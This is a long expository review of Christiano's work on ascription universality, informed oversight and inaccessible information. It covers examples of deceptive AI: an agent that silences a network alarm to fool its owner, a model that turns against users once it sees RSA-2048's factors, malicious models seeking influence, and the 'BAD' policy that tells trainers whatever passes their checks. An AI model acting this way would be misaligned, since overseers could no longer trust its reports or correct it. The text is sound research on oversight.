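For perfect Bayesians with the same starting probabilities, this leads back to the argument of 2016. Let I₁ be the evidence behind 𝔼¹, and suppose it includes everything that 𝔼 and 𝔼² know. Then I₁ settles whether Φ is true, and the law of iterated expectations gives

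𝔼[X | Φ] = 𝔼[ E[X | I₁] | Φ ] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ]

But dominance also applies to imperfect reasoners. In the 2016 example, the overseer is smarter than its agent but can't find the agent's two secret primes. The overseer doesn't dominate the agent, because anyone who learned the beliefs of both would trust the agent about the primes.

The overseer in the 2016 game was more capable by assumption. In 2019, Christiano defined the advantage the overseer needs, so that anyone proposing an overseer has to show that it has this advantage. He hadn't shown that any system has it. Adam Shimi, who wrote an introduction to universality in 2020, thought its main contribution was to pose the open problem of finding a theory of what it takes for one system to understand another completely. He treated ascription universality as a partial answer.

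### Why the viewpoint's trust might be enough

If A[C] dominates C from some viewpoint, the holder of that viewpoint believes that A[C] is better informed than C, but this belief may be false. Christiano thought its truth couldn't be guaranteed, because C may get lucky by making an assumption that is implausible according to A[C] but turns out to be right.

He thought the belief was enough because people work on AI safety when they have reason to expect something bad to happen. Suppose C plans to trick A[C]. If A[C] dominates C from their viewpoint, they don't expect the trick to succeed. Something bad may still happen, but they have lost that reason to expect it.

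Dai asked whether "expect" meant a probability above one half. Christiano meant something stronger, that if C is up to something A[C] can't detect, its being up to something should not be evidence that harm is coming. In his example, C designs a computer with a backdoor that would let an attacker take control. If the backdoor will work, A[C] will know about it.

This reassurance is weaker if someone tries many computations and keeps the one that succeeds. If each of a million computations has an independent one-in-a-million chance of fooling its overseer by luck, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. Christiano addressed this by treating the selection as part of C, so the overseer has to dominate the whole process.

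Another possible objection is that the definition is too easy to satisfy, because a viewpoint that doesn't understand C's methods may have no reason to trust C's beliefs. Christiano's counterexample was a C that searches for a program that labels its training images correctly, then runs the program on a new image. The viewpoint has reason to trust the program because it worked on the training images. A[C] therefore can't ignore the patterns the program uses, such as a curve that typically appears in pictures of dogs. Shimi found this convincing, but pointed out that it depends on the conjecture that every good heuristic has a simple enough explanation.

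Shimi at first opposed relying on a viewpoint because he took it to mean that a risk doesn't matter as long as humans can't see it. Hubinger pointed out that the viewpoint must keep trusting A[C] whatever finite information it receives about the beliefs of A[C] and C. Shimi then thought the condition was much stronger, though he still wasn't sure it was enough. The condition is limited because Φ covers only facts about the two sets of beliefs, so a viewpoint could still stop trusting A[C] if it later learned something about the world that neither A[C] nor C believed.

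### When the overseer lacks a fact

Under this definition, a universal overseer has to know every fact that the viewpoint knows. A commenter on *Towards formalizing universality* gave the example of a random number that the holder of the viewpoint has just thought up. If it is 7, and 𝔼¹ knows only that it is a whole number from 1 to 10, then 𝔼[X] is 7 and 𝔼¹[X] is 5.5. The two sides of the equation differ, although the secret has nothing to do with whether 𝔼¹ knows more than 𝔼². The commenter suggested a different condition:

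𝔼[X | 𝔼¹[X]] = 𝔼[X | 𝔼¹[X], Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

The viewpoint can now keep its own knowledge. Once it is given 𝔼¹'s estimate of X, nothing else about the two tables may change the viewpoint's estimate. The secret number example passes this test because both sides equal 7.

Christiano replied with the example of a quantity X = Z[Y], where Y is either 0 or 1. The viewpoint knows Y, but 𝔼¹ doesn't. Both 𝔼¹ and 𝔼² know Z[0] and Z[1], but the viewpoint doesn't. For example, suppose there are two boxes, each equally likely to contain 10 or 30 coins, independently of the other. Z[0] and Z[1] are the numbers of coins in the boxes, Y says which box someone will open, and X is the number of coins they will find.

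1. The viewpoint knows that Y = 1, so it knows that X = Z[1].
2. 𝔼¹ and 𝔼² know that box 0 contains 10 coins and box 1 contains 30. They think either box is equally likely to be opened, so both estimate X at 20.
3. The viewpoint learns that 𝔼¹[X] is 20. One box must therefore contain 10 coins and the other 30, but the viewpoint can't tell which is which, so it estimates X at 20 too.
4. The viewpoint then learns that 𝔼²[Z[1]] is 30, and its estimate of X rises to 30.

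The new condition fails because learning about 𝔼² changed the viewpoint's estimate from 20 to 30, even though 𝔼² knows nothing that 𝔼¹ doesn't. The original condition also fails. The missing fact causes this problem even when it concerns something that neither 𝔼¹ nor 𝔼² has worked out, because the viewpoint can combine that fact with what they do know.

One remedy is for the person whose viewpoint matters to be the judge. Christiano noted that a debate he judged himself might be universal from his own viewpoint, but a debate judged by someone else could be universal for him only if he believed that the judge knew everything he knew. Similarly, Google's engineers might conclude that their AI serves its users reasonably well, and a user with different beliefs might disagree. Christiano thought this was no worse than the situation with other products engineers build.

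The remedy conflicts with Christiano's plan to restrict the inputs that each human sees. A restricted human loses any knowledge they can use only when they see large inputs, so an overseer built from such humans can't be universal from the viewpoint of an unrestricted human. People would have to assess the overseer from a less informed viewpoint, and Dai objected that a sensible person doesn't trust a viewpoint less informed than their own. He thought Christiano had yet to supply a large part of the theory.

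Christiano compared the situation to learning that you would expect an AI to be safe if you knew little chemistry. The AI might still cause a chemical disaster that a chemist could foresee, but he thought the result should be reassuring overall. He also accepted that needing such a result suggested that his definition was deficient. He hoped that a better one would define justified belief directly, without the viewpoint. But philosophers had long worked on similar problems without getting as far as he needed, and he saw no immediate way to approach the question.

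### Whether behaviour reveals beliefs

Another commenter questioned the step of reading beliefs into C. They had previously shown that an agent's preferences can't in general be deduced from its outputs, even using a rule that favours simple explanations, and argued that beliefs present the same problem. If a chess program makes a losing move, it may want to win and have misjudged the position, or it may want to lose and have judged the position correctly. To choose between these explanations, someone has to add an assumption about how the program is irrational. On this view, people assign beliefs to C instead of discovering them, and the Spanish speaker and the liar are two cases of this general problem.

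Christiano could accept much of this because he didn't assume that there is any fact about what a system believes. He took this position when answering a related question, whether a program that adds two numbers has beliefs about the rules of addition. Since A[C] has to dominate the results of every reasonable method, nobody has to decide whether the chess program wants to win. He would even let a method credit the adding program with beliefs about what pleases God, because the viewpoint has no reason to trust made-up beliefs. C is hard to dominate only when it has done work that makes its beliefs accurate.

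This avoids having to find a single correct interpretation, but it makes the definition depend heavily on the word "reasonable". If the permitted methods are too narrow, they will miss knowledge that C uses but doesn't state. If they are too broad, a method could solve a hard problem itself and attribute the solution to C. A[C] would then have to match work that C never did. *Universality and the "Filter"* (2021) tried to replace "beliefs" with the facts that shape a computation's actions. This requires a theory of which facts cause which actions, but the post didn't provide one.

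### A harmful lookup table

*Nuances with ascription universality* (Hubinger, 2019) described a system that could look safe only because it no longer does any reasoning. If an AI is deceiving its programmers, its stated beliefs leave out part of its reasoning, so a reasonable method can find beliefs that it hasn't disclosed. A table that lists what the AI would have output in every situation behaves just as harmfully, but anyone who examines only the table's internal reasoning will find nothing hidden.

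Although nobody expects a real AI to be a giant lookup table, Hubinger argued that training can do a lot of optimisation that isn't visible in the finished model. For example, a powerful amplified system could train a smaller one to give unsafe responses without passing on the reasoning behind them. Tools that made the whole finished model transparent would then not be enough unless people could also see into the training process.

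Hubinger used a slightly different definition, in which a system's stated beliefs must contain as much information as any other way of reading beliefs into that system. In a reply to *Nuances with ascription universality*, Christiano said that Hubinger's definition was probably the better approach in the long run. Under Christiano's own definition, the table is easy to dominate, whatever malicious reasoning went into it. The training process that produced the table can be hard to dominate, and he thought this was the computation an overseer should try to understand.

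## 2019: informed oversight restated through universality

At the start of 2019, alongside *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano published a second post called "Informed oversight". He now described the problem as working out everything the agent knows about how good a proposed action is. In 2016 he had assumed that the overseer was more capable overall than the agent and asked what else it needed. In 2019 he answered that the overseer must be more capable in a stronger sense, by knowing everything the agent knows that bears on the action.

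### Defending a computer network

Christiano's new example is an agent that defends a computer system against attackers. The owner gives it a high reward whenever no attack appears to have happened, so the agent searches for actions that will make the owner believe there was none. It could stop the attacks, or it could disable whatever would reveal them. Similarly, an agent rewarded for acquiring resources could acquire them, or it could convince its owner that they have resources that don't exist.

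The owner can't fix this by watching everything the agent watches. A person who sees a sequence of bits cross a connection learns almost nothing unless they know what those bits will do when they arrive. Christiano argued that even a mundane gap in the owner's understanding could hide an attack as effectively as seeing nothing at all. Unlike the overseer in the 2016 plagiarism example, who hadn't read the copied book, the owner may have all the data and lack only the agent's interpretation of it.

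### How universality would solve the problem

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah summarised the universality posts in January 2020 and gave a short version of Christiano's argument. Let U(a) be the true value of an action a. As before, 𝔼¹ stands for the overseer's beliefs, 𝔼² for the agent's, and 𝔼 for those of the people deciding whether to trust the arrangement.

1. The overseer rewards each action with its own estimate of that action's value, 𝔼¹[U(a)].
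2. The agent chooses a₁ over a₂. Assume that training has worked and that the situation resembles the ones in training, so the agent picks whichever action earns more. Leaving ties aside, 𝔼¹[U(a₁)] > 𝔼¹[U(a₂)].
3. Let D = U(a₁) − U(a₂). Step 2 then says that 𝔼¹[D] > 0. This is a fact about the overseer's estimates that a sufficiently precise reading can establish, so it can serve as Φ in the dominance condition.
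4. If the overseer dominates the agent, 𝔼[D | Φ] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[D] | Φ]. The right side averages only positive numbers, so it is positive, and the people also expect a₁ to be better.

Suppose a₁ patches a flaw in the network and a₂ silences the alarm. An overseer that doesn't know what a₂ does might score a₁ at 0.8 and a₂ at 0.9, so the agent will choose a₂. But the agent knows that a₂ leaves the flaw open. An overseer that dominates the agent knows this too and might score a₂ at 0.1, so the agent gets a higher score by choosing a₁.

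Steps 1 to 3 hold for any overseer, including a badly informed one. People can adopt the overseer's preference as their own because the overseer dominates the agent. They can keep that preference even after learning that the agent thinks a₂ is much better, because Φ may also include facts about the agent's beliefs. If the overseer didn't dominate the agent, learning this would be a reason to worry.

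The argument gives no protection against harm that neither party foresees. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper that adopts informed oversight as one of its approaches, states this limit explicitly. Its principle is that overseers should know everything the system knows, including rules of thumb that the system learned in training and can't explain. When asked about a plan's side effects, the system will either describe them honestly or decide to hide them, and a decision to hide them will appear in its reasoning. The paper describes the approach as tractable in principle but leaves open whether it will work in practice.

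Christiano also considered an agent that exploits a predictable flaw in its overseer's reasoning, such as a habit of overlooking certain consequences. A universal overseer would know about the flaw because the agent does. Christiano thought that if the overseer kept reasoning the same way, it would in some sense be endorsing that reasoning. This is not very reassuring, because people can know they have a bias and still be unable to correct it.

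### Wei Dai's questions

After reading the new post, Dai still wasn't sure why there was a problem. He asked why the overseer couldn't just give an action a low rating if it can't follow the rationale. The agent would then do no better than its overseer, but amplification could make the overseer more capable later.

Christiano replied that some actions have good consequences because of regularities that are very hard to discover, and that intelligent behaviour may depend heavily on these regularities. An agent that can't use them won't be competitive. Amplification might eventually produce an overseer that understands one such action, but by then there would be more sophisticated actions that it didn't understand. The rule would also be hard to apply because the overseer understands some but not all of the consequences of every action, so it couldn't restrict the agent to actions it fully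 understands.

Dai suggested that the overseer could instead see from experience that an action works. Christiano answered that this puts the overseer back in the position of the network's owner, since the agent may know that the results only look good. He also didn't think it would be enough for the agent to explain its proposals. The overseer sometimes needs to hear why an action is bad, which leads to debate and the question of whether it works. An agent may also know something from a complicated pattern across its training data, which a hint can't convey.

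Dai and Christiano were confused partly because they were discussing different overseers. Dai had in mind an approval-directed agent's overseer, which rewards an action only if it can anticipate good consequences itself, whereas the network's owner judges by results. Christiano acknowledged that he had been switching between explaining why the cautious overseer would be uncompetitive and explaining why the obvious way to make it competitive would be unsafe. With informed oversight, the overseer could anticipate whatever the agent could, so there would be no need to choose between competitiveness and safety.

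Dai guessed that the agent's advantage was a kind of memory, since training changes the agent with every example while the overseer begins each evaluation from the same state. He proposed letting the overseer look at the training data. Christiano agreed that this access is a reason to think the problem might be solvable, but saw no guarantee that an overseer studying the data would find everything that gradient descent had found.

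One of Dai's objections was that people run a similar risk when they make their own decisions. Someone with an imperfect attack detector might try many ways of protecting a network, including one that happens to fool the detector. They would then see "no attack" and use that method again. Christiano had said that people who make sophisticated decisions understand why they work, unless they get lucky or run a very powerful search. But he also thought an overseer needed to reason from past success, so Dai's case is hard to dismiss as an exception. Informed oversight helps if the agent knows the detector has been fooled, but in Dai's example nobody knows, so the overseer has no hidden knowledge to obtain.

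They also discussed whether the agent could imitate the overseer instead of seeking reward. Christiano thought this would remove the need for informed oversight in outer alignment but not in inner alignment, where a model trained by imitation might still use its reasoning to pursue other goals. He kept reinforcement learning because he didn't see how imitation alone could be competitive. Dai wondered what training on reward could add if the amplified overseer could already demonstrate the desired performance. Another participant suggested that finding an action the overseer approves of might take much less computation than imitating the overseer, and Christiano agreed.

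Using a better-informed overseer to provide rewards takes extra resources. If one evaluation takes ten times the resources of one decision by the agent, evaluating every decision brings the total to eleven times what the agent uses alone. Evaluating one decision in twenty adds only 50%. Christiano therefore considered a resource-intensive overseer acceptable if training needs few evaluations. Dai asked whether an agent trained on such sparse rewards would keep up with one trained on a simple reward that is easy to compute.

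Dai's last question was how informed oversight differs from transparency, the study of what happens inside a model. Christiano said transparency serves two purposes in his approach. The overseer needs to know what the agent knows to judge its behaviour, and when the agent would behave differently. Informed oversight is the first of these. He gave it a separate name because the solution may look nothing like what transparency researchers now do.

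Christiano thought that dealing with inner alignment also required informed oversight. One participant imagined an agent searching for plans that serve a malicious aim but look good to the overseer when accompanied by an ordinary explanation. Rejecting confusing plans wouldn't stop such an agent. Dai replied that further training should favour similar agents that care more about looking good, until the malicious aim disappears. The answer was that, in practice, reinforcement learning doesn't reliably find the best agent.

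### Four kinds of computation

Universality helps only if an overseer can match whatever training has put into the agent. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano examined four kinds of computation that might make this difficult, in a discussion he called extremely informal. His overseer is HCH with access to the training data, reasoning like a careful Bayesian. In three of the cases (deduction, modelling and alien reasoning), the computation C searches for a program f that answers past questions correctly, then runs f on new ones.

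In the simplest case, f deduces its answers from facts and axioms. One axiom might be that Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying. HCH can follow the deductions, check how well the axioms explain the data, and use Bayes' rule to decide how far to trust them. Suppose Bob twitches during 80% of his lies according to the axiom and 20% according to the alternative, and he twitched during eight of the ten lies in the data. The data are then 4⁶, or 4,096, times as likely under the axiom. If HCH initially gave the axiom a probability of 1%, it should now give it about 98%. It can then repeat f's deductions and reach the same conclusions about new questions.

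In physical modelling, f simulates a situation and reads the answer from the result. HCH can confirm that the simulation predicts well, but it also has to interpret what the simulation contains. Christiano imagined an atom-by-atom simulation of a room with Alice and Bob in it. The computation tracks only the positions and movements of atoms, but a reasonable method might ascribe to it many beliefs about Alice and Bob. HCH has to recover those beliefs from the atoms.

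Christiano expected that many effective kinds of reasoning would be less familiar than either of these. His example of alien reasoning is a program that forecasts whether the stock market will rise today by filling in a large table of numbers. Each proposition has a row and a matching column, and each entry is meant to be the probability that the row's proposition and the column's proposition are both true. Where the row and column stand for the same proposition, the entry is meant to be the probability of that proposition.

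The program first limits the table to numbers that satisfy certain rules. If the context establishes that the central bank has cut interest rates, the probability of "rates were cut and the market rises" must equal the probability of "the market rises". If two propositions together imply a third, the probability that the first two are both true can't exceed the probability that the first and third are both true. The table must also be positive semidefinite, as any table of actual probabilities of this kind would be.

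Many tables satisfy these rules, so f picks the one with the largest determinant, a number calculated from the table's entries. In simple cases, this means treating propositions as independent unless a rule connects them. For example, suppose a table covers one certain proposition and two others with probabilities fixed at 0.6 and 0.5. If no rule connects those two, the determinant is largest when the entry for both being true is 0.3, as it would be for independent events. Finally, f reads the probability that the market will rise from the chosen table.

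There is a mathematical argument for why such tables should tend to be accurate, but Christiano didn't want the overseer to depend on it. Finding the argument might be much harder than finding f, and a comprehensible version might be much longer than f. He also expected that many good methods would have no clean argument for them. A universal overseer would therefore have to learn from f's success that f's reasoning works. It could learn fairly easily that f's market forecasts are good, but would find it harder to know how to interpret the rest of the table and whether to trust it, since the past forecasts test only one entry.

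The fourth case is self-improvement, where C contains a process f that designs a new method g, and may use g after very little testing. People similarly trust new code when they understand why it should work. Because g has almost no track record, the reason to trust it is that f had good grounds for expecting it to work. An overseer that dominates f knows those grounds and can use them when it tries to dominate g. Christiano was tentatively optimistic about this case and much more worried about opaque computations that simply work.

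### Bridging hypotheses

The difficulty in both the simulated room and the table is that a computation contains unlabelled quantities that represent facts about the world. Christiano's remedy was to search for a bridging hypothesis, a proposed rule for translating these quantities into familiar facts. Such a rule might map certain arrangements of atoms in the room to Alice smiling, and would map each row of the table to the proposition it stands for.

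HCH could test a bridging hypothesis by checking whether it explains high-level facts that HCH already knows, for example by showing Alice smiling when the data record that she smiled. HCH could also check whether the hypothesis explains the computation's own structure. For example, if row 12 means "rates were cut" and row 30 means "borrowing became cheaper", the rule linking the two rows makes sense. Christiano hoped that finding the translation wouldn't be much harder than finding f, because a simulation that explains high-level facts must already encode part of the correspondence.

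For the table, Christiano compared two explanations of f's success. The first is that applying the rules implied by a certain translation and then maximising the determinant produces good predictions. The second is that the world itself tends to fit tables with large determinants under that translation. If true, the second explains both why f follows the rules and why its predictions succeed. He hoped that this would make it the simpler explanation, and that a Bayesian would come to trust the whole table. He called this speculative, partly because he had no formal account of Bayesian reasoning for this case.

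This is the translation problem that ELK would pose in 2021, also known as ontology identification. Suppose one bridging hypothesis maps a pattern of atoms to "Alice is happy" and another maps it to "an observer would think Alice is happy". If people can check only what observers report, both may fit the evidence equally well. The choice then depends on which hypothesis the overseer considered more likely to begin with. Christiano hoped that the overseer would favor the simpler translation exactly when people would accept it on reflection, but he gave no argument that it must. HCH has to state its beliefs in plain English, and Shah had a related doubt about whether this would work when a computation encodes its own beliefs in a physical simulation.

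### Ramanujan and the analogy with reverse engineering

Alex Zhu questioned whether HCH could match a different kind of opaque reasoner. In *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* (2019), he considered an AI that proves theorems the way the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan did. Ramanujan compiled nearly 3,900 results and often couldn't say how he had reached them. He was once asked about a street with houses numbered from 1 to n, where the numbers to the left of house x have the same sum as those to its right. The task was to find x and n, with n between 50 and 500, and the answer is house 204 of 288. Ramanujan immediately gave a continued fraction that solved the whole class of such problems. He explained only that he had known the answer must be a continued fraction and that it then came to his mind.

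Zhu accepted that people who break their reasoning into explicit steps can check Ramanujan's results, as mathematicians have done for most of them. But he doubted that such people could reproduce the intuitions behind the results, and he thought HCH would have to do this to be universal.

Dai guessed that HCH would have to reverse engineer the theorem prover, perhaps by first developing a new theory of how to reason under mathematical uncertainty. Christiano had assumed that HCH could dominate a computation using a budget only a constant k times larger than the computation's, but Dai thought the budget needed for reverse engineering could grow much faster than the size of the computation.

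In March 2019, Dai expressed this worry through two analogies. If informed oversight means fully reverse engineering a model, then an overseer that trains a model by gradient descent understands every part of it and is in effect programming it by hand in small steps. To Dai, this seemed unlikely to compete with AI systems that design other AI systems freely, let alone with ordinary machine learning. Dai asked what, if anything, was wrong with the analogies.

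Christiano replied that a universal overseer may rely on an intuition because it works. The overseer has to do more only when the intuition also reflects facts about the world that can't be checked against its track record. For example, if a mathematician's hunches keep leading to provable theorems, the overseer can trust the next hunch of the same kind, but it has to decide whether to believe any facts the hunches suggest that nobody can verify. Christiano gave linear regression, which fits a straight-line formula to data, as a simple contrast. Running a regression is much easier than choosing the formula by hand, but the resulting formula probably contains no knowledge that its user lacks. An overseer therefore needs to learn what knowledge a model contains, which is a narrower task than understanding everything the model does.

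This weakens the analogy with programming by hand, but it leaves the problem of claims that nobody can check. Christiano suggested that the overseer could trust such claims too if "this process outputs true statements" was more plausible at the outset than "this process outputs true statements just in the cases I can check". Dai objected that the second possibility might still have a probability of almost 50%, which would be unsafe in a scheme that relies on many such judgments.

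Both hypotheses predict the same record, so checking more cases doesn't change their relative odds. Suppose the second takes ten more bits to describe, and the overseer halves its initial probability for each extra bit. The odds against it are then 1,024 to 1. Over a hundred independent choices like this, the chance of at least one error is about 9%. If neither hypothesis is simpler, each gets a probability of 50%, as Dai feared.

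Christiano asked where the 50% came from, and thought a process that was wrong only outside the checked cases probably wouldn't be catastrophic. A process that told the truth to gain trust and later exploit it would be. Its output wouldn't show everything going on inside it, and dominating the process would require knowing what was hidden. His reply explains when the danger is greatest, but a description of universality can't by itself make the honest hypothesis more probable.

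### Other uses for a universal overseer

Christiano's companion posts applied universality to other parts of his plan, including guarantees about what an agent will do after training. An agent might behave well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a particular 617-digit number, and then turn against its users. An overseer who knows everything the agent knows now may still miss this, because the agent may not yet know that it will turn. Christiano proposed an adversary that looks for situations in which the agent would behave unacceptably. The adversary couldn't show the agent the factors without finding them, but it could describe "a world in which someone has factored RSA-2048" and examine how the agent would respond.

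The adversary's descriptions need limits, because no agent would pass if the adversary could propose "a world in which the agent has killed everyone". Shah had been sceptical of an earlier version of the plan but became more optimistic once he saw that interpretability tools were meant to inform the overseer and the adversary, both of which can become more capable along with the agent. He still thought a guarantee would be hard to obtain, because training would have to remove every case in which the agent works against people.

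Another post covered model-based reinforcement learning, in which a system learns a model of the world and a measure of value, then searches for a good plan. Some candidate models might be malicious, predicting accurately at first to gain influence over the system. A malicious model knows its own aims, so a universal HCH would know them too and could reject the model. Alternatively, HCH could supply the starting probabilities for the models. If these probabilities were better informed than the malicious models' own assumptions, those models would predict less well and lose influence.

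The measure of value raises the bridging problem again. If the model is a detailed physical simulation, the system must find the people in it and work out how happy they are. Universality is necessary because any fact the model "knows" may affect how good a plan is. In Shah's account, whether it is also sufficient depends on what it means for a simulation to "know" that someone is happy, and on what kind of universality people can achieve.

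Christiano also wanted to use universality to guard against harmful processes arising within HCH. In a tree of 10¹⁰⁰ people, ideas could compete and spread much as genes do, and Shah noted that selection among them could be much stronger than the evolution that produced humans. The people might then collectively carry out a harmful process even though they meant well. In a reply to *Nuances with ascription universality*, Christiano said he expected the right definition of universality to serve both this purpose and informed oversight.

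He proposed a filter that reads the record of HCH's work. It looks for the best argument that the record is problematic, then decides whether that argument is good enough to reject the record. The filter repeats this check three times and takes the majority result. It uses a version of HCH whose own work also passes through the filter. If a harmful process can be said to know how it will break HCH, a universal filter knows this too and can block it.

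Suppose HCH goes wrong with probability ε on every question, and the filter goes wrong with probability kε because of its larger budget. The vote fails if at least two of three independent checks fail, which has a probability of about 3k²ε². With ε at one in a million and k at 10, that is three in ten billion. But some questions may be especially likely to cause failure. If a question makes each check fail 90% of the time, the majority fails about 97% of the time, so voting makes failure slightly more likely. Christiano apparently hoped that a small filtered HCH could detect the harmful part before it spread, but Shah said he didn't understand this part of the argument well enough to judge it.

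*Universality and the "Filter"* illustrates the idea with a welfare team that decides to turn everyone's skin blue because this scores well on the team's measures. The filter consults health data and literature that the team ignored, and finds reasons not to do it. The post acknowledges that nobody has yet defined what counts as a problem or as a useful way of finding one.

Shah found the application to informed oversight most convincing, where universality provides exactly what the overseer lacks. He saw a more general danger in using a perfect search to find the most convincing argument, because the argument might be convincing for the wrong reasons. The definition of universality doesn't exclude this, since it requires only that people trust the overseer's beliefs over the agent's. Shah thought Christiano hoped to prevent it by using the filter and restricting the inputs each human sees.

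## 2020: inaccessible information and the model that says what pleases

Universality is a condition on what an overseer knows. In *Inaccessible Information*, Christiano (2020) approached the same gap through training. He asked which of a model's learned facts its trainers can get it to report.

His example is a model that predicts what Alice will say next. Developers can train it by comparing its predictions with her words. To predict well, the model may build a detailed picture of what she is thinking, but nobody can check a report of her thoughts against the thoughts themselves. The developers can use that picture indirectly, for example by asking what Alice would say if someone offered her a job, but the answer is only another prediction about her words.

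### Which facts training can reach

Let S be a set of facts. Christiano considered two ways in which having the facts in S can give the trainers more facts.

- **Checking.** If the trainers can check a fact themselves, using facts already in S, that fact belongs in S too.
- **Transfer.** Take some of the facts in S and find the simplest model that provides them. If that model also gets some further fact right, the further fact belongs in S.

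The accessible facts are the smallest set closed under both rules, meaning that neither rule adds anything new to it. All other facts are inaccessible.

Claims can be checked to different degrees, so Christiano distinguished them by whether anyone could test them even once during training. Researchers could run an experiment to get evidence about what Alice would do if her employer offered her a raise, but they couldn't test what she would do in conditions that nobody can create.

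Transfer is harder to judge. A model trained to predict the next minute, hour and day may also predict the next year accurately. For example, if the simplest such model were an accurate physical simulation, its users could run it for longer. Christiano called this sort of transfer "dicey" and said he didn't know whether long-term predictions were accessible.

Alice's words are accessible because the trainers can check them. Her thoughts fail the first test and probably the second. Even if the simplest predictor of her words contains a good model of her thoughts, its output is still words that she might say. It would need an extra part to turn the internal model into a description that people can understand, and predicting her words does not require that part. Christiano expected it to be common for a model to do almost all the work of finding an inaccessible fact in order to predict an accessible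 one, and to lack only the part that would make the inaccessible fact understandable to people.

He gave similar pairs from ordinary life. A bank statement is accessible, but how much money its owner really has may not be. The same may hold for a cough and the state of the immune system behind it, or for senators' votes and the alliances that produce them. Whether an argument is convincing is accessible, but whether it is correct may not be, which matters directly for debate.

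In *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information*, Alex Flint (2020) imagined a world that has machine learning but not Newtonian mechanics. Its astronomers train a network on a few hundred days of planetary positions, and it accurately predicts the planets' positions far into the future. Presumably the network has in some sense discovered the law of gravity, but nobody can read the law off its weights. The astronomers could train it to output an explanation with each prediction, but because they don't know the law, they can't reward explanations for being correct, only for being short and sounding plausible.

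A commenter on Flint's post doubted that the network would contain Newton's laws at all, since ancient astronomers predicted positions in the sky without them. The objection is fair, because a network that had only learned a table of cycles would contain no law of gravity to extract. More generally, good predictions don't prove that a model has worked out the fact its trainers want to learn.

Christiano wasn't much worried about scientific theories, because they are usually very simple. He worried more about knowledge that resembles intuition. For example, a programmer may feel that some code will be hard to maintain but have little to support this except that such feelings have been right before. A large trained model could hold a lot of this kind of knowledge. The stock-market table of 2019 raised the same difficulty. Christiano later said that *Inaccessible Information* was basically about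 the hard cases he had described in *Towards formalizing universality*.

The framing did change, though. The 2016 and 2019 work described a gap between two reasoners, so the remedy was a better-informed overseer. By 2020 the gap had become one between the information a model uses and the information training can get it to report. A fact can be inaccessible even to a clever trainer with ample resources if no available check depends on it and the simplest model doesn't report it.

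### M, M* and BAD

Christiano left open the possibility that people could get at inaccessible information, despite its name. He compared three models that share the same knowledge of the world.

- **M** reports accessible facts as well as it can. It can predict what Alice will say but can't answer "Is Alice actually happy with the situation?"
- **M\*** uses all of M's machinery and adds a translation module that puts M's picture of Alice's mind into words. This is the model people want.
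- **BAD** also uses M's machinery. When someone asks it a question, it uses M to work out which answer will most please the person training it, and gives that answer. Christiano called this the instrumental policy.

M is easy to rule out. It neither describes Alice's thoughts nor makes up a credible story about them, so the trainers can penalise it for failing to give consistent and plausible answers. BAD is harder to rule out. Suppose the trainers measure an answer y to a question x by a loss L(x, y), where lower is better. They have to be able to calculate L, so its value is an accessible fact, and M can predict accessible facts. BAD outputs whichever y has the lowest predicted L(x, y).

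This is also why BAD may be simple. It only has to add to M a substitution of one question for another, and M can already answer the new question. M* has to add a translation module that M doesn't have. Suppose M takes 1,000 units to describe, the translation module 300, and the substitution 50. M* then has a length of 1,300 and BAD 1,050. If both answer well enough to reach the lowest loss, and training picks the simplest model that does, it picks BAD. If each unit is one bit, and each extra bit halves a model's initial probability, BAD starts out 2^250 times as probable as M*.

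The result also depends on how well M understands its trainers. In the table below, training picks the model with the lowest sum of length and loss. The figures are invented, and M's length stays the same throughout to keep the sums simple.

| Model | Length | Loss if M understands its trainers poorly | Sum | Loss if M understands them well | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 1,000 | 600 | 1,600 | 600 | 1,600 |
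| M* | 1,300 | 0 | 1,300 | 0 | 1,300 |
| BAD | 1,050 | 400 | 1,450 | 0 | 1,050 |

M* wins when M's model of its trainers is poor, because BAD then mispredicts which answers will please them. Once that model is good, BAD makes no such mistakes and wins because its description is shorter. Christiano thought that by the time M and M* reached human level, BAD should already have a loss as low as that of M*. BAD's loss may even be lower, since the truth sometimes looks a little wrong to the person checking it. If honest answers add 30 units to M*'s loss, its sum rises to 1,330 and BAD's stays the same.

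Stricter checks don't obviously help. To reverse the result, the trainers would need a test that penalizes BAD at least 250 units more than it penalizes M*. But the outcome of any test they can run is accessible, so a capable M can predict it and BAD can choose an answer that passes. Christiano granted that consistency checks and long answers complicate the argument, and that humans aren't very good at lying, but he still thought the basic idea was solid.

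The argument's weak point is its assumption that the substitution is shorter than the translation. Nobody had measured either, and Christiano said only that BAD "may be" much simpler. If a model already represented Alice's happiness in a form close to the English word, the translation module might be tiny and training could favor M*. The argument is strongest for models whose internal concepts are very different from human ones.

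BAD made the feared failure much more definite. The cheating agent of 2016 copied a book or hid a message, and the network's defender of 2019 silenced an alarm. One could imagine a countermeasure for each of these tricks. BAD is a general recipe for turning any sufficiently knowledgeable model into one that passes whatever checks its trainers devise. The resulting model gives true answers wherever the trainers can check, because those answers have the lowest loss there, so a long record of correct answers is no evidence against BAD. ELK's human simulator is very similar.

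### Correct transfer that nobody can recognise

Hubinger pointed out in a comment that the instrumental policy is also a problem for the definition of accessibility. The simplest model that provides the checkable facts might itself be something like BAD. Its outputs about everything else could then be false or misleading, so he asked why those further facts should count as accessible.

Christiano answered that they count only if the model gets them right. A model that transfers to the statement "the weight of Neptune is 100kg" doesn't make the weight of Neptune accessible. He also offered a version that he described as more formal but less correct:

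1. Treat each question as a function f that gives an answer in every possible world, and encode it as R(f).
2. Find the simplest function g that maps R(f) to the answer in the real world, for every accessible f.
3. A new question f* is accessible if people can check its answer, or if they can find an encoding R and an input r* for which g(r*) is the true answer to f*.

This version is too broad, because if f* is a yes-or-no question, some input will usually produce the right answer by accident. Fixing it would require a rule for which r* properly represents f*, and that is part of what the trainers are trying to find out.

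Hubinger accepted the clarification but thought correct transfer was still of little use, because someone who can't tell it from incorrect transfer has no reason to trust either. People could rely on transfer anyway and hope it was correct, but this would favour whoever had aims that happened to transfer well. Human values seem less likely to transfer well than the values of most AIs.

The objection is good, and it makes the outlook worse. People who want to act on a model's answer need it to be right and need grounds for believing it, while an AI pursuing some goal that transferred correctly only needs the answer to be right.

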